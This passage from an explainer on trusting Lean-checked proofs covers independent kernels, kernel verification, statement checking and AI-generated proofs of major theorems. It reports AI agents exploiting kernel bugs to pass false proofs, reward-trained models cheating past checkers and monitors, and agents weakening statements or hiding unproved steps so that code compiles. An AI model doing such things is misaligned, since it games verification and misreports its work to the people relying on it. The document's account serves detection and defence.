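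Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that the file appeared so soon after the report about nanoda, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suspects that both bugs were discovered then because models strong enough to find them had become available. De Moura advises keeping every checker up to date.

### More checkers or a smaller kernel

Paulson doubts that independent checkers are worth the trouble. He wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case in which one had detected a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compared storing complete proofs for such a checker to towing a spare car everywhere, then finding that it doesn't work either when your own car breaks down.

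Two days later de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the mistakes from Selsam's search. In September nanoda caught two attacks that an OpenAI agent had built from a single bug. Independent checkers can therefore catch errors that the official kernel misses, although these cases came from people testing the kernel, not from a theorem that anyone believed.

Lean now makes such checks easier to run. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the command `lake check`, which exports a proof and has the official kernel recheck it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a hostile file can do. The export contains definitions and proofs as data, with no program to run. The `--paranoid` option also runs four other kernels and a version of the official one that stops if something corrupts its memory.

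Using kernels written in different programming languages helps with faults below the kernel. The September runtime bug could corrupt the official kernel's memory on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes free, but it did not affect kernels built without Lean's runtime. In the same release, the developers began requiring a newer version of GMP, a library for large-number arithmetic, because bugs in older versions could make Lean produce unsound results in rare cases.

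Running more kernels does not make every use of Lean safe. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof that Lean 4.33.1 marked as checked. The proof exploited a fault outside the kernel, where the compiled code for a function that extracts parts of a text did not match the function's definition in the logic. As in the Vasc proof, relying on compiled code adds an extra axiom, so listing the axioms gives the reader a warning.

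Paulson would prefer simpler kernels. In Lean and Rocq, the kernel has to handle complicated definitions, such as the nested types behind the Collatz bug. HOL systems start from a few axioms and build recursive functions and data types from them outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot produce a contradiction. Paulson acknowledges that this is hard work, but he agrees with Bertrand Russell that it is more honest than postulating what one wants.

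The Collatz bug supports Paulson's view, because it was in the sort of code he would keep out of a kernel. But moving to a HOL system would be a large step for people whose work depends on Mathlib. Lean's developers are trying to get some of the same benefit by writing simpler kernels for the existing logic. For people who care most about soundness, Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4, and above all Candle, a version of HOL Light that has itself been proved correct.

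### Proving a kernel correct

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what a proof about a kernel can establish. Gödel showed that a consistent logic strong enough for a certain amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If such a logic could prove both that its kernel accepts every valid proof and that the kernel never accepts a proof of a contradiction, it could prove its own consistency. So to certify a kernel, one has to assume something beyond the logic it checks, or settle for certifying a kernel for a weaker logic.

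In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, Harrison did both for a model of the system's 400-line kernel. He first removed HOL's axiom that an infinite type exists (the axiom of infinity). Every type can then be interpreted as a finite set. The types are built by starting with a one-member type and a type for the two truth values, then forming types of functions. There are 4 functions from truth values to truth values and 16 functions from those to truth values, and the number stays finite however long one continues. All these finite sets fit inside a single infinite set. In full HOL, one can prove that such a set exists, and therefore that the weaker version is consistent.

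This doesn't work for full HOL, where one can start with the whole numbers, form the set of all their subsets, then the set of all subsets of that, and so on without end. HOL can't prove that any set is big enough to contain all of these. Harrison therefore added an axiom that there is an infinite size ι, larger than the size ℵ₀ of the whole numbers, such that

if κ < ι, then 2^κ < ι

A set of size κ has 2^κ subsets, so taking subsets never gets beyond ι. Standard set theory already proves that such a size exists, so the added assumption is modest.

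The result for the weaker logic is still useful because almost all the programming bugs in HOL systems have involved renaming variables. For example, it is true that for every number x there is a number y greater than x. If a program puts y in place of x without renaming anything, it gets "there is a number y greater than y". Such a mistake causes a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity, so a proof for the weaker logic can rule it out.

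Harrison's proof was about a model of the kernel rather than the code itself, and it left out the rules for adding definitions. HOL Light itself checked the proof, so a bug in HOL Light could have let through a false proof that HOL Light was sound. Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere would affect this proof. He added that people could also check the proof in Isabelle, which works quite differently inside.

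In October 2026 Lean included a kernel called con-leche that has a consistency proof. The AI model Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts is true in some collection of sets, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction. It assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent, because Gödel's theorem requires an extra assumption of this sort. If the proof is correct, it rules out programming mistakes in con-leche.

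Lean's official kernel checked that proof. Harrison's reason for not worrying is less convincing here, because AI models had found ways to get false proofs past that kernel over the summer. Nothing suggests that Claude did this, but the possibility makes a second check by an unrelated kernel more valuable.

A correct kernel can also go wrong if a faulty compiler builds it. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure. To pass both kernels, a false proof would have to exploit faults in both the Lean and Rust compilers or their runtimes, and the two are very unlikely to have the same fault. Using both kernels is also a practical defence against Thompson's attack, since an attacker would have to hide a back door in both compilers.

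The proof for lean4lean is not yet complete. In August it did not cover the definitions behind the Collatz bug, and lean4lean had the bug. De Moura thinks people would have found the bug when they verified that part, and in October he expected the work to be complete within a few months.

### Has anyone believed a false theorem because of such a bug?

Proof checkers accepted several false statements in 2026, but usually people were deliberately trying to make them do so. None of the accounts mentions mathematicians building on any of these statements. Harrison reports at least one earlier case in which someone announced that a theorem prover had solved an open problem, but a bug in the prover was responsible. He does not name the problem or say whether the claimed result was false.

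A false theorem that nobody noticed would not appear in any of these accounts. DeMillo and Lipton worry about what would happen if one got into a shared library. Any statement would follow from it, and AI systems could produce thousands of proofs that depend on it.

A theorem could depend on a bug in the kernel, but people can look for such a theorem more easily than they can repeat the work of thousands of referees. After repairing a kernel, they can run it on the old proofs, and any that relied on the fault will fail. Con-leche checked all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. That is strong evidence that no theorem in the version it checked depends on a bug like those found over the summer.

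Very large projects are harder to recheck. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic released in September 2026 has over 13 million lines, another repository has more than 50 million, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion. De Moura says that external kernels, as Lean uses them now, cannot handle projects that large. Extra checks matter most for the longest proofs, because people are least likely to read them, but those checks may not be available.

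### A bet on the next flawed proof

In September 2026 two formal-methods specialists bet $256, with the winnings going to charity, on whether a flawed AI-written proof in Lean would fool experts within a year. To count, the proof must pass comparator and attract attention, for instance by claiming a significant result. At least two experienced Lean programmers must spend time on it, and it must take at least 48 hours for anyone to find the flaw.

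The person betting that this will happen has about eight years' experience with formal methods and also works in cybersecurity. Companies are keen to train AI on proofs because a program can mark them automatically, but the bettor points out that models trained for reward often learn to cheat. A model that learns to get past both Lean and the systems monitoring it might also fool human reviewers. The bettor has learned from security work not to assume that anyone will find every hole.

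The other bettor reviews code that extends Lean, and expects more soundness bugs and more cheating. He doubts that a cheat would survive inspection for two days. Code that interferes with Lean usually has to call conspicuous functions, which reviewers can search for. They can also safely examine the exported proof in several ways. For example, if someone writes out the bad definition from the Collatz file as ordinary Lean code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. He worries more about a small cheat in a very large file, since an AI system can easily produce 100 million lines.

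Finding out that a proof is bad can take much less time than finding the line of the kernel that let it through. Someone took three days to isolate the bug behind the false Collatz disproof. Even the first bettor, whose side that delay might seem to favour, concedes that anyone who reviewed the file could tell that it was cheating.

The bet also covers proofs whose formal statement is subtly wrong. The second bettor admits he has said little about these, and they may be his weak point, because every kernel will correctly accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

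## What must a person still check after a computer has accepted a proof?

In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who writes the blog Xena, published four questions to ask before trusting a theorem because Lean has checked it, especially if an AI system wrote the code.

| Question | How to answer it | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | Read the statement and the definitions behind it | Someone who knows the mathematics and Lean |
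| Does the code compile? | Build it in a sandbox | Anyone with a big enough computer |
| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | List the axioms and compare the statement with a trusted copy | Anyone who can run the tools |
| Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel? | Run other kernels, for example with de Moura's `lake check` | Anyone who can run the tools |

Programs can do most of the checking, but a person must still read the statement. Buzzard had no reason to expect OpenAI's October results to fail any of these checks, but nobody had yet finished checking many of the papers.

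### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Buzzard gives a two-line Lean definition, named `FermatsLastTheorem`, of the statement that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean compiles the definition without errors, but the statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Excluding only the case where a, b and c are all 0 would not fix it, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A correct version must require that a and b are both positive.

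When a statement compiles, Lean has confirmed only that it makes grammatical sense. Anyone who tried to prove this statement would eventually notice the mistake, because no proof would compile, but someone trying to refute it might not. Lean would accept a very short proof that the statement is false, and a reader who looked only at its name could conclude that Fermat was wrong. Disproofs are common enough for this to matter. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts counterexamples to 78 of the 372 problems in OpenAI's release.

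A mathematician who knows Lean would usually catch the missing condition at once, but other conventions are easier to overlook. Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026), in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, explain that Lean defines division by every real number, setting y/0 to 0. The statement "1/x = 0 has a solution" is therefore true in Lean, where x = 0 is a solution, although it is false on paper. Because of this convention, Mejari and colleagues also had to state a condition that an author might leave out. They wanted to recover a number θ from φ and y = φθ by computing y/φ. If φ is 0, Lean computes 0/0 = 0 whatever θ was, so the theorem needs the assumption that φ is not 0.

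### When the definitions are longer than the theorem

One of the OpenAI papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The written proof is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function. Leech and colleagues conclude that there is little room to rig the statement. People have reviewed Mathlib's definitions and many projects use them, so a reader needs to check only the nine lines.

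Mathlib doesn't yet define everything that mathematicians study. The Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relates the shape of certain spaces to the equations that describe them. According to Xena, a proposed Lean version relies on over 10,000 lines of new code just to state the conjecture, because Mathlib lacks notions such as the cycle class map.

The company Axiom announced in October 2026 that it had formalized the classification of finite simple groups. The file with the final statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. Most of those lines are proofs that a reader can skip, but Buzzard estimates that the crucial definitions take up about 5,600 lines. They include the definitions of all 26 sporadic groups, the finite simple groups that belong to no infinite family. Mathlib still lacks most of these. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to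 have checked the crucial definitions carefully.

A proof assistant can check the steps of a proof, but a person must still check the definitions. Reading 5,600 lines of definitions is far less work than reading thousands of pages of proof, but the computer helps less with it, because a wrong definition can compile and support a long chain of correct theorems.

### Is a proof evidence that the statement is right?

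Buzzard says that by far the strongest evidence for Axiom's formal statement is that the code proves it. According to the classification, every finite simple group is on a certain list. If the code had mistakenly described some other group in place of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, the real Monster would be a simple group missing from the list. The statement would then be false, and no proof would compile. A completed proof is therefore good evidence that the definitions don't leave out any finite simple group.

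An accepted proof is much weaker evidence that the definitions of the listed groups include no extra groups than that they omit none. If the theorem is only that every finite simple group is on the list, adding a group that doesn't belong makes it no harder to prove. A definition of the list so loose that every finite group satisfied it would make the theorem trivial. An overly narrow definition of "simple" would also make the proof easier, because there would be fewer groups to classify.

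The evidence is weaker still if whoever writes the proof can also change the definitions. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe using AI agents to formalize part of the proof of MIP\* = RE, a theorem about what someone can verify by questioning two provers who share quantum entanglement. When a proof was difficult, an agent might add an assumption or weaken the conclusion until the code compiled, a problem the researchers call "statement drift".

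One lemma in the paper equates a sum over the edges of a graph with a matrix expression. An early draft defined the sum to be that expression, so the equation held by definition and the lemma's actual claim was left unproved. Another lemma requires projectors (a kind of quantum measurement) that stay close to a given measurement on its original space. The first formal version allowed a trivial projector on an unrelated one-dimensional space. It compiled, but it couldn't be used in the next stage of the argument.

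Some of these faults came to light when later stages relied on what the lemmas were supposed to supply. A final theorem has no later stage to test it this way. Buzzard's remark is fair as a comparison for Axiom's classification, because nobody had reported a careful human check, but it doesn't make such a check unnecessary. A conjecture that is still unproved, like Hodge's, lacks even this evidence.

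### How much of OpenAI's release did Lean check?

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counts 722 papers on 372 problems in the release of 6 October. Sources give different figures for how much of the release came with Lean code. Buzzard says around 45% of the papers did, or about 325, but also refers to 290 theorems with Lean code. Leech and colleagues say 42% came with a complete Lean certificate.

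These figures are compatible if they count different things. Several papers may deal with one problem and share its Lean code. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, marks Lean code by family of papers, and its 40 families in theoretical computer science contain 73 papers. Buzzard's 45% covers papers with any Lean code, while the 42% covers only complete certificates. If the 42% is a share of all 722 papers, it comes to about 303, close to Buzzard's 290 theorems. If it is a share of the 372 problems, it comes to only about 156, which is harder to reconcile with his figure.

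More important for a reader, Buzzard found that in around 38 of the 290 cases the Lean code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove, without restrictions, Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, not the conjecture, though Buzzard calls that already an impressive achievement. theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on Mastodon, believes that the code accompanying a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same shortcoming.

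OpenAI never said that the code in these cases proved the main theorems. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI released the collection while some formalizations were incomplete. Excluding the 38 leaves about 252 theorems whose code at least states the main result. But four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

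OpenAI warned in its notes, quoted in the *OpenAI Math Collection*, that some results without Lean code "could have issues". Retraction Watch reports that the company withdrew the three papers with the sign error within a day. Leech and colleagues add that 14 other papers needed repairs, which they consider normal at the frontier of research. The sign error invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn papers and a construction that the other two relied on. Someone who relies on an unformalized paper therefore also has to check which of its compan ­ion papers it depends on.

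An earlier OpenAI release was easier to inspect. In August 2026 the company published ten mathematical results with a file listing twelve main theorems, where each one appears in the Lean code, and which axioms it uses. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that checking the translation therefore means reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The file gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", so a person may not have compared the statements before publication.

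In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish the achievement claimed in the announcement from both the proposition in Lean and the theorem in the paper. Even if the proposition and the theorem match perfectly, that doesn't show that the result is new or that its authors have credited earlier work.

### A checked theorem with an unchecked paper

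The theorem in a paper can match the formal one while the written proof is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, tried this with a small example. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The theorem is that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof based on the factorization

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²

At x = 0 the right-hand side is −1, but p(0) is 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), and neither factor is negative for the values in question. The model returned a correct Lean proof that used these factors. Lean had now checked the theorem, but the written proof still contained the error.

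Bastounis and colleagues then looked at OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. Lemma 8.6 in the paper estimates a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest estimate in the Lean code uses m + 5, so it requires a smoother input for the same kind of conclusion. The two arguments also sum different series. Another estimate, for pressure, differs in both the bound and the method of proof.

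Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they do not say that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. The mismatch between the paper and the Lean code matters little to someone who needs only the theorem. But anyone who wants to use the paper's version of Lemma 8.6 elsewhere can't rely on Lean for it and has to check its proof separately.

They also prove that no general method can reliably resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that the problem is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. But this result covers all possible texts, so people can still compare one lemma with its translation. When they asked GPT-6 Astra about Lemma 8.6, it found the extra derivative in under four minutes.

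A formalization may also deliberately use a different proof from the original. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (Chow, Liao and Qin, 2026) describes a Lean proof of Richard Hamilton's 1982 theorem about the possible shapes of certain three-dimensional spaces. The Lean proof follows a later argument instead of Hamilton's own, so its acceptance supports the theorem but doesn't check the proof Hamilton published.

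### Compiling 13 million lines

Fermat's Last Theorem is quick to state in Lean, but compiling its proof can require an unusually powerful computer. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formalization. As he recounts on Xena, he put the code in a sandbox, since AI-generated code could in principle delete his files, and tried to compile it, but his computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company then gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it.

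Few readers have such a machine, so most people who accept this formal proof rely on someone else's word that it compiled. Whether a proof compiles is a simpler matter than what a referee judges, and anyone with the hardware can repeat the test. On the Lean community's chat forum, Rute (2025) recommended checking first that a proof compiles, because many proofs by amateurs and AI systems did not.

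Code that compiles today may not compile later. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how the AI agents that write a website applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind the site's claims. Two of the files no longer compiled under the newest release of Lean, and the agents repaired both without changing a statement. Naming the release to use would have prevented the confusion, but only one of the site's 25 sets of instructions had done so.

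Running more kernels did not check whether the site's pages described the proofs correctly. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. The agents corrected those statements and left another 20 possible mismatches for later. Many of those files prove something exact about their own definition, while the page describes what the definition is meant to represent.

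### What a list of axioms leaves out

Lean's list of axioms includes any assumptions the authors have added, and it also shows whether they used `sorry`, a placeholder for an unfinished step. Rute would allow some extra axioms, since one might stand for an important earlier result that is too hard to formalize. But he thinks "every axiom makes the proof twice as hard to trust".

The list of axioms has to come from the specific theorem and a known release of Lean. Artificial Wasteland gives a one-line proof about even numbers that depends on two standard axioms in one release and three in the next. The file had not changed, but Lean had found a different proof of a supporting fact. The extra axiom makes no difference to most mathematicians, but eight theorems on the site now used an axiom despite promises on their pages to avoid it.

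A proof with a clean list of axioms can still be missing a step, because an author can make the step a condition of the theorem instead of an axiom. "If the key lemma holds, then the theorem holds" may have a complete proof even when nobody has proved the key lemma. This happened during the MIP\* = RE project. Lu and colleagues report that on 29 April 2026 only the main theorem still contained an explicit `sorry` placeholder, yet 114 of the 283 tracked results were not fully formalized. Agents had assumed that some constructions existed instead of building them. When the team restored the intended statements, the number of placeholders rose from one to ten, although the project was now closer to a real proof.

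Contradictory conditions are worse, because they make a theorem true whatever it concludes. For example, no whole number lies strictly between 3 and 4, so any statement about every such number is true. Rute warns that inconsistent variables declared before a theorem can have this effect. Lean's axiom list would still look normal, so a reader has to check whether anything can satisfy all the conditions at once.

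### Comparing against a trusted statement

A reader can use comparator to check that the author has proved the theorem the reader asked for. According to Reservoir, a directory of Lean packages, comparator uses a challenge file, which states the theorem and may have `sorry` in place of a proof, and a solution file, which contains the same theorem with its proof. The reader also lists the axioms the proof may use.

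According to the instructions copied on Ecosyste.ms, comparator checks that everything the statement uses has the same definition in both files and that the proof uses only the permitted axioms. If an author secretly redefined "prime" in the solution file, the file would fail the check. The result depends on conditions listed on Reservoir, including a working sandbox and a correct kernel.

Comparator doesn't check whether the challenge file states the intended theorem. If the challenge were to disprove Buzzard's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, a solution would pass. The file that Buzzard examined for Lech's conjecture is one of OpenAI's comparator challenges, but the statement it contains is Corollary 5.4, so a pass would prove the corollary without settling the conjecture.

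New problems go through careful review before the Lean project adds them to its leaderboard for AI formalization, and comparator checks the solutions automatically. The organizers want problems that need mostly existing Mathlib definitions and perhaps a page of extra setup, which leaves less to review.

### Testing definitions and auditing them

Besides reading a definition, a person can check it by proving simple facts that should follow from it. For example, the smallest sporadic group, M₁₁, has 7,920 elements, so a definition of M₁₁ must be wrong if someone can prove that it gives a group of a different size. Trying small cases would also reveal the zeros in Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem.

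Such test lemmas catch only the mistakes that would make them fail. Two different simple groups, known as A₈ and PSL₃(4), each have 20,160 elements. If a programmer confused them, it would still be possible to prove that the group is simple and has the right size. Testing for an element of order 15 would distinguish them, because only A₈ has one. Someone has to know enough group theory to choose that test.

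Lu and colleagues combined automated tests with human review. One program flagged results that still relied on unproved intermediate assumptions. It would have flagged 63 results on 6 May and none on 11 May. Another checked for theorems that assumed their own conclusions. These programs detect only known patterns, so reviewers still had to examine the definitions and constructions. People and programs made 21,651 review comments on the project, more than half of which concerned the mathematics or its agreement with the paper.

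The finished library has 126,367 lines. An author of the original paper compared the main formal theorems with the published ones, and worked with the team to review the definitions behind them down to Lean's basic notions. An author is close to the ideal reader for this, but may read a definition as saying what they originally meant. The team recorded 25 places where the paper and the formal proof initially disagreed. Some led to corrections of the paper, including the addition of two conditions missing from the theorem. A reader who assumed the Lean code was wrong wherever it differed from the published version would have changed correct code to match errors in the paper.

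Chow and colleagues faced a similar task with 1.9 million lines of Lean. Their system included AI agents that looked for proposed statements that were false, vacuous or too strong. A counterexample proves that a statement is false, but a failed search is only weak evidence that a definition is right, especially if the agent shares the misunderstanding of whoever wrote it. Chow and colleagues leave people responsible for choosing the definitions and judging whether the formal statements match the mathematics they are supposed to express.

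People make mistakes in that comparison too. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an audit of one of OpenAI's August proofs in which the auditors reported an apparent error in a lemma. The original formula contained the probability of failure, written as the probability of success with a bar over one symbol. Software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped the bar. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, but the auditors withdrew it after looking at the typeset page.

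## Is a proof that no one has understood good enough?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. He published about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files and a four-page announcement, but no paper setting out the argument. This ruled out a mismatch between paper and code, but left mathematicians very little to read. Alpöge said he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics in the proof.

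Even a patient reader would have struggled to understand the code. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, estimates that reading it once would take more than 13 working years, assuming 100 characters to a line and a reading speed of 1,000 characters a minute. According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, only one of the files contained any comments.

### What the code proves

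The Riemann hypothesis concerns how closely the number of primes follows a simple prediction. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by supposing that each whole number x above 1 had a probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime, independently of the others. Adding up these probabilities for every x up to n predicts the number of primes in that range. The hypothesis is that the true count never differs from the prediction by much more than √n. Up to a billion, the prediction is about 50,849,235 and the true count is 50,847,534. The difference is about 1,700, well below the square root of a billion, which is about 31,600.

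Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function. Mathlib's version is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not 1 or one of the numbers −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2. On paper the function is undefined at 1, but Lean has to give it a value there. The generalized Riemann hypothesis makes the corresponding claim for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions that govern, for example, how many primes end in 3. The five main theorems in Alpöge's code cover both hypotheses.

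### A day of checking

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), in which they declared "full confidence" in the proof and answered Buzzard's four questions one by one. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. Volunteers had written a separate file that contained only the statement and imported only Mathlib, and two programs had confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several kernels had accepted the export.

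Two number theorists published detailed records of their own checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported on the day of the release that everything had compiled by 16:43 UTC and that nanoda had accepted the full export in under 28 minutes. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, finished four checks the next day on computers at the University of Waterloo.

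| Check | Who reported it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | Sutherland, Rubinstein | No errors |
| List the axioms behind the five theorems | Sutherland, Rubinstein | Lean's three standard axioms only |
| Run every file through Lean's kernel again | Sutherland, Rubinstein | All accepted |
| Run nanoda | Sutherland, Rubinstein | Accepted; Rubinstein's run covered the 1,484,729 declarations the theorems depend on |
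| Run lean4lean | Sutherland | Accepted every file |
| Run con-leche and con-ron | Lean and Mathlib communities | Accepted |
| Run Tenet (in C#) and tenet-jvm (in Java) | Jay | Accepted |
| Compare the theorem with Mathlib's statement | Lean and Mathlib communities | Identical, according to two tools |

De Moura had warned that external kernels could not cope with the very largest projects, but they coped with this one.

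Claude helped to find the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One might worry that the proof and the checks share an error, but people wrote the checkers nanoda and lean4lean, and dozens of others arrived at the same exported file.

The joint statement certifies only the Riemann hypothesis and does not mention the generalized version. Sutherland and Rubinstein checked all five theorems, and Rubinstein also explains why the formal statements mean what a number theorist would take them to mean. Their pages are the place to start for anyone who needs the generalized hypothesis.

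### What people have worked out since

An online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), maps the argument in 14 components and sums it up in three steps:

1. A certain sum over the primes up to x stays below roughly √x throughout long stretches of x, and there are such stretches arbitrarily far out.
2. If the zeta function had a zero with real part above 1/2, the sum could not stay that low, so there is no such zero.
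3. The zeros form a mirror image around the line where the real part is 1/2. Since there are none to the right of the line, there are none to the left.

The last two steps use well-understood methods. Lean checked them separately for the guide, with the first step as an explicit assumption. The difficulty is in the first step, which draws on several large theories. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who told *Quanta Magazine* that the argument uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

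Rubinstein has gone into more detail. On 21 November he posted a 164-page working guide, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini, which grew to 265 pages by the next day. He deduces the Riemann hypothesis from an inequality he calls (M), which limits a weighted sum over prime powers, and two other estimates that he proves using published theorems. He does not prove (M), but reduces it to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory. He proves none of these outright, though he works through the simplest case in full. A reader of the guide can therefore learn why the Riemann hypothesis follows if the thirteen hypotheses are true, but not why they are true.

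Volunteers on a project called rh-trim tried to shorten the code. Jay reports that they found the final argument makes up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds the tools for it, including whole theories that Mathlib lacks. Deleting everything the theorems didn't use would have shortened the code by about 8% at most, and the volunteers never got the trimmed version to compile.

Rewriting worked much better. On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, posted a new version of the development that has the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines of code, more than 99% fewer than the original. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, but the new version compiles in one to two hours on a computer with 12 processor cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, if Mathlib is already in place. Rubinstein reported the next day that six kernels had accepted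 the new version. Reading it at Cutts's speed would take about 16 working days, though hardly anyone could follow the argument at that pace.

There is also a readable edition of about 300,000 lines of code, with explanations and a guide to the files. It is four times as long as the compact edition but is probably less work for a person to check.

The page counts in circulation reveal little. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first said a written version would be more than 250,000 pages long, then called that figure a "joke". Landymore gives 60,000 pages instead. Jay had used the larger number to estimate that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages.

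### Does it count as a proof?

A year before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg said that he would not regard a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a proof. Cutts quotes him as saying, "I just don't care that that exists." Ellenberg thinks the point of a proof is to produce understanding.

DeMillo and Lipton argue similarly in their attack on OpenAI's October release. They say that a machine-checked proof nobody can read conveys a single bit of information, verified or not verified, and "fails to function as a proof at all". They see a proof as a message between people, who use its techniques on other problems. They write that learning that a machine has solved a problem tells us no more about the universe than learning that a supercomputer has calculated π to the trillionth digit.

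In *After Math* in September, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) discussed OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result and distinguished two kinds of proof. A logical proof is one that a machine can check without understanding it. An intelligible proof gives mathematicians ideas they can grasp, share and build on. De Toffoli and Duede accept that a Lean proof "secures certainty", but say that a real solution must be both logical and intelligible. The two used to go together because nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first understanding why the theorem was true.

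In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn warned about the opposite failure, a great insight with incomplete proofs, which they said could become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration". Their example was a theorem by the geometer William Thurston. The following year Thurston replied in an essay, *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, that mathematicians make progress by helping people understand mathematics. He thought people still wanted to understand a proof even when they knew the theorem was right, and that the dispute over the four colour theorem had little to do with doubts about its truth.

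In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede also discuss Alpöge's result in terms of trust. They argue that mathematicians value a proof because it gives them a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, and because each of them could, in principle, check it alone.

Aaronson and the Lean community treat checking a proof and explaining it as separate tasks. On 20 November, before the certification, Aaronson was "not 100% sure" but bet that the proof would stand. He noted that several AI results without Lean certificates had needed to be withdrawn, but so far no result with a certificate had. He also wrote that mathematicians would be satisfied only when they could reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which would probably take years. The joint statement likewise ends by looking forward to work that explains the proof's new ideas.

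Much of this disagreement is about the word "proof". The arguments are easier to judge if readers ask separately whether Alpöge's release gives people a reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis, an explanation of why it is true, and methods they can use elsewhere.

### A reason to believe

The release does well on this point. Mathematicians previously had only huge calculations, and now they have a derivation that several kernels have checked from the axioms.

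De Toffoli and Duede's point about trust does not count against the Lean proof, because most people who believe any theorem rely on someone's word, just as most who believe this result rely on the Lean community's. Since the compact edition appeared, a sceptic with a good desktop computer can repeat the check at home, whereas no single person can check the classification of finite simple groups by reading it. A very patient person could even check the Lean proof by hand, since each step follows fixed rules. If being able to check a proof alone "in principle" were enough, this one would qualify, so De Toffoli and Duede have to rest their case on intelligibility. Duede and Davey had argued that a person can know a theorem by relying on a well-understood checker, even if nobody could survey the proof. That fits the later articles, because someone can know that a theorem is true without having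 the kind of solution required in those articles.

As DeMillo and Lipton point out, a kernel outputs only yes or no, but that answer can be very useful. Lucas likewise showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite without finding its factors, and Cole later confirmed the result by finding them.

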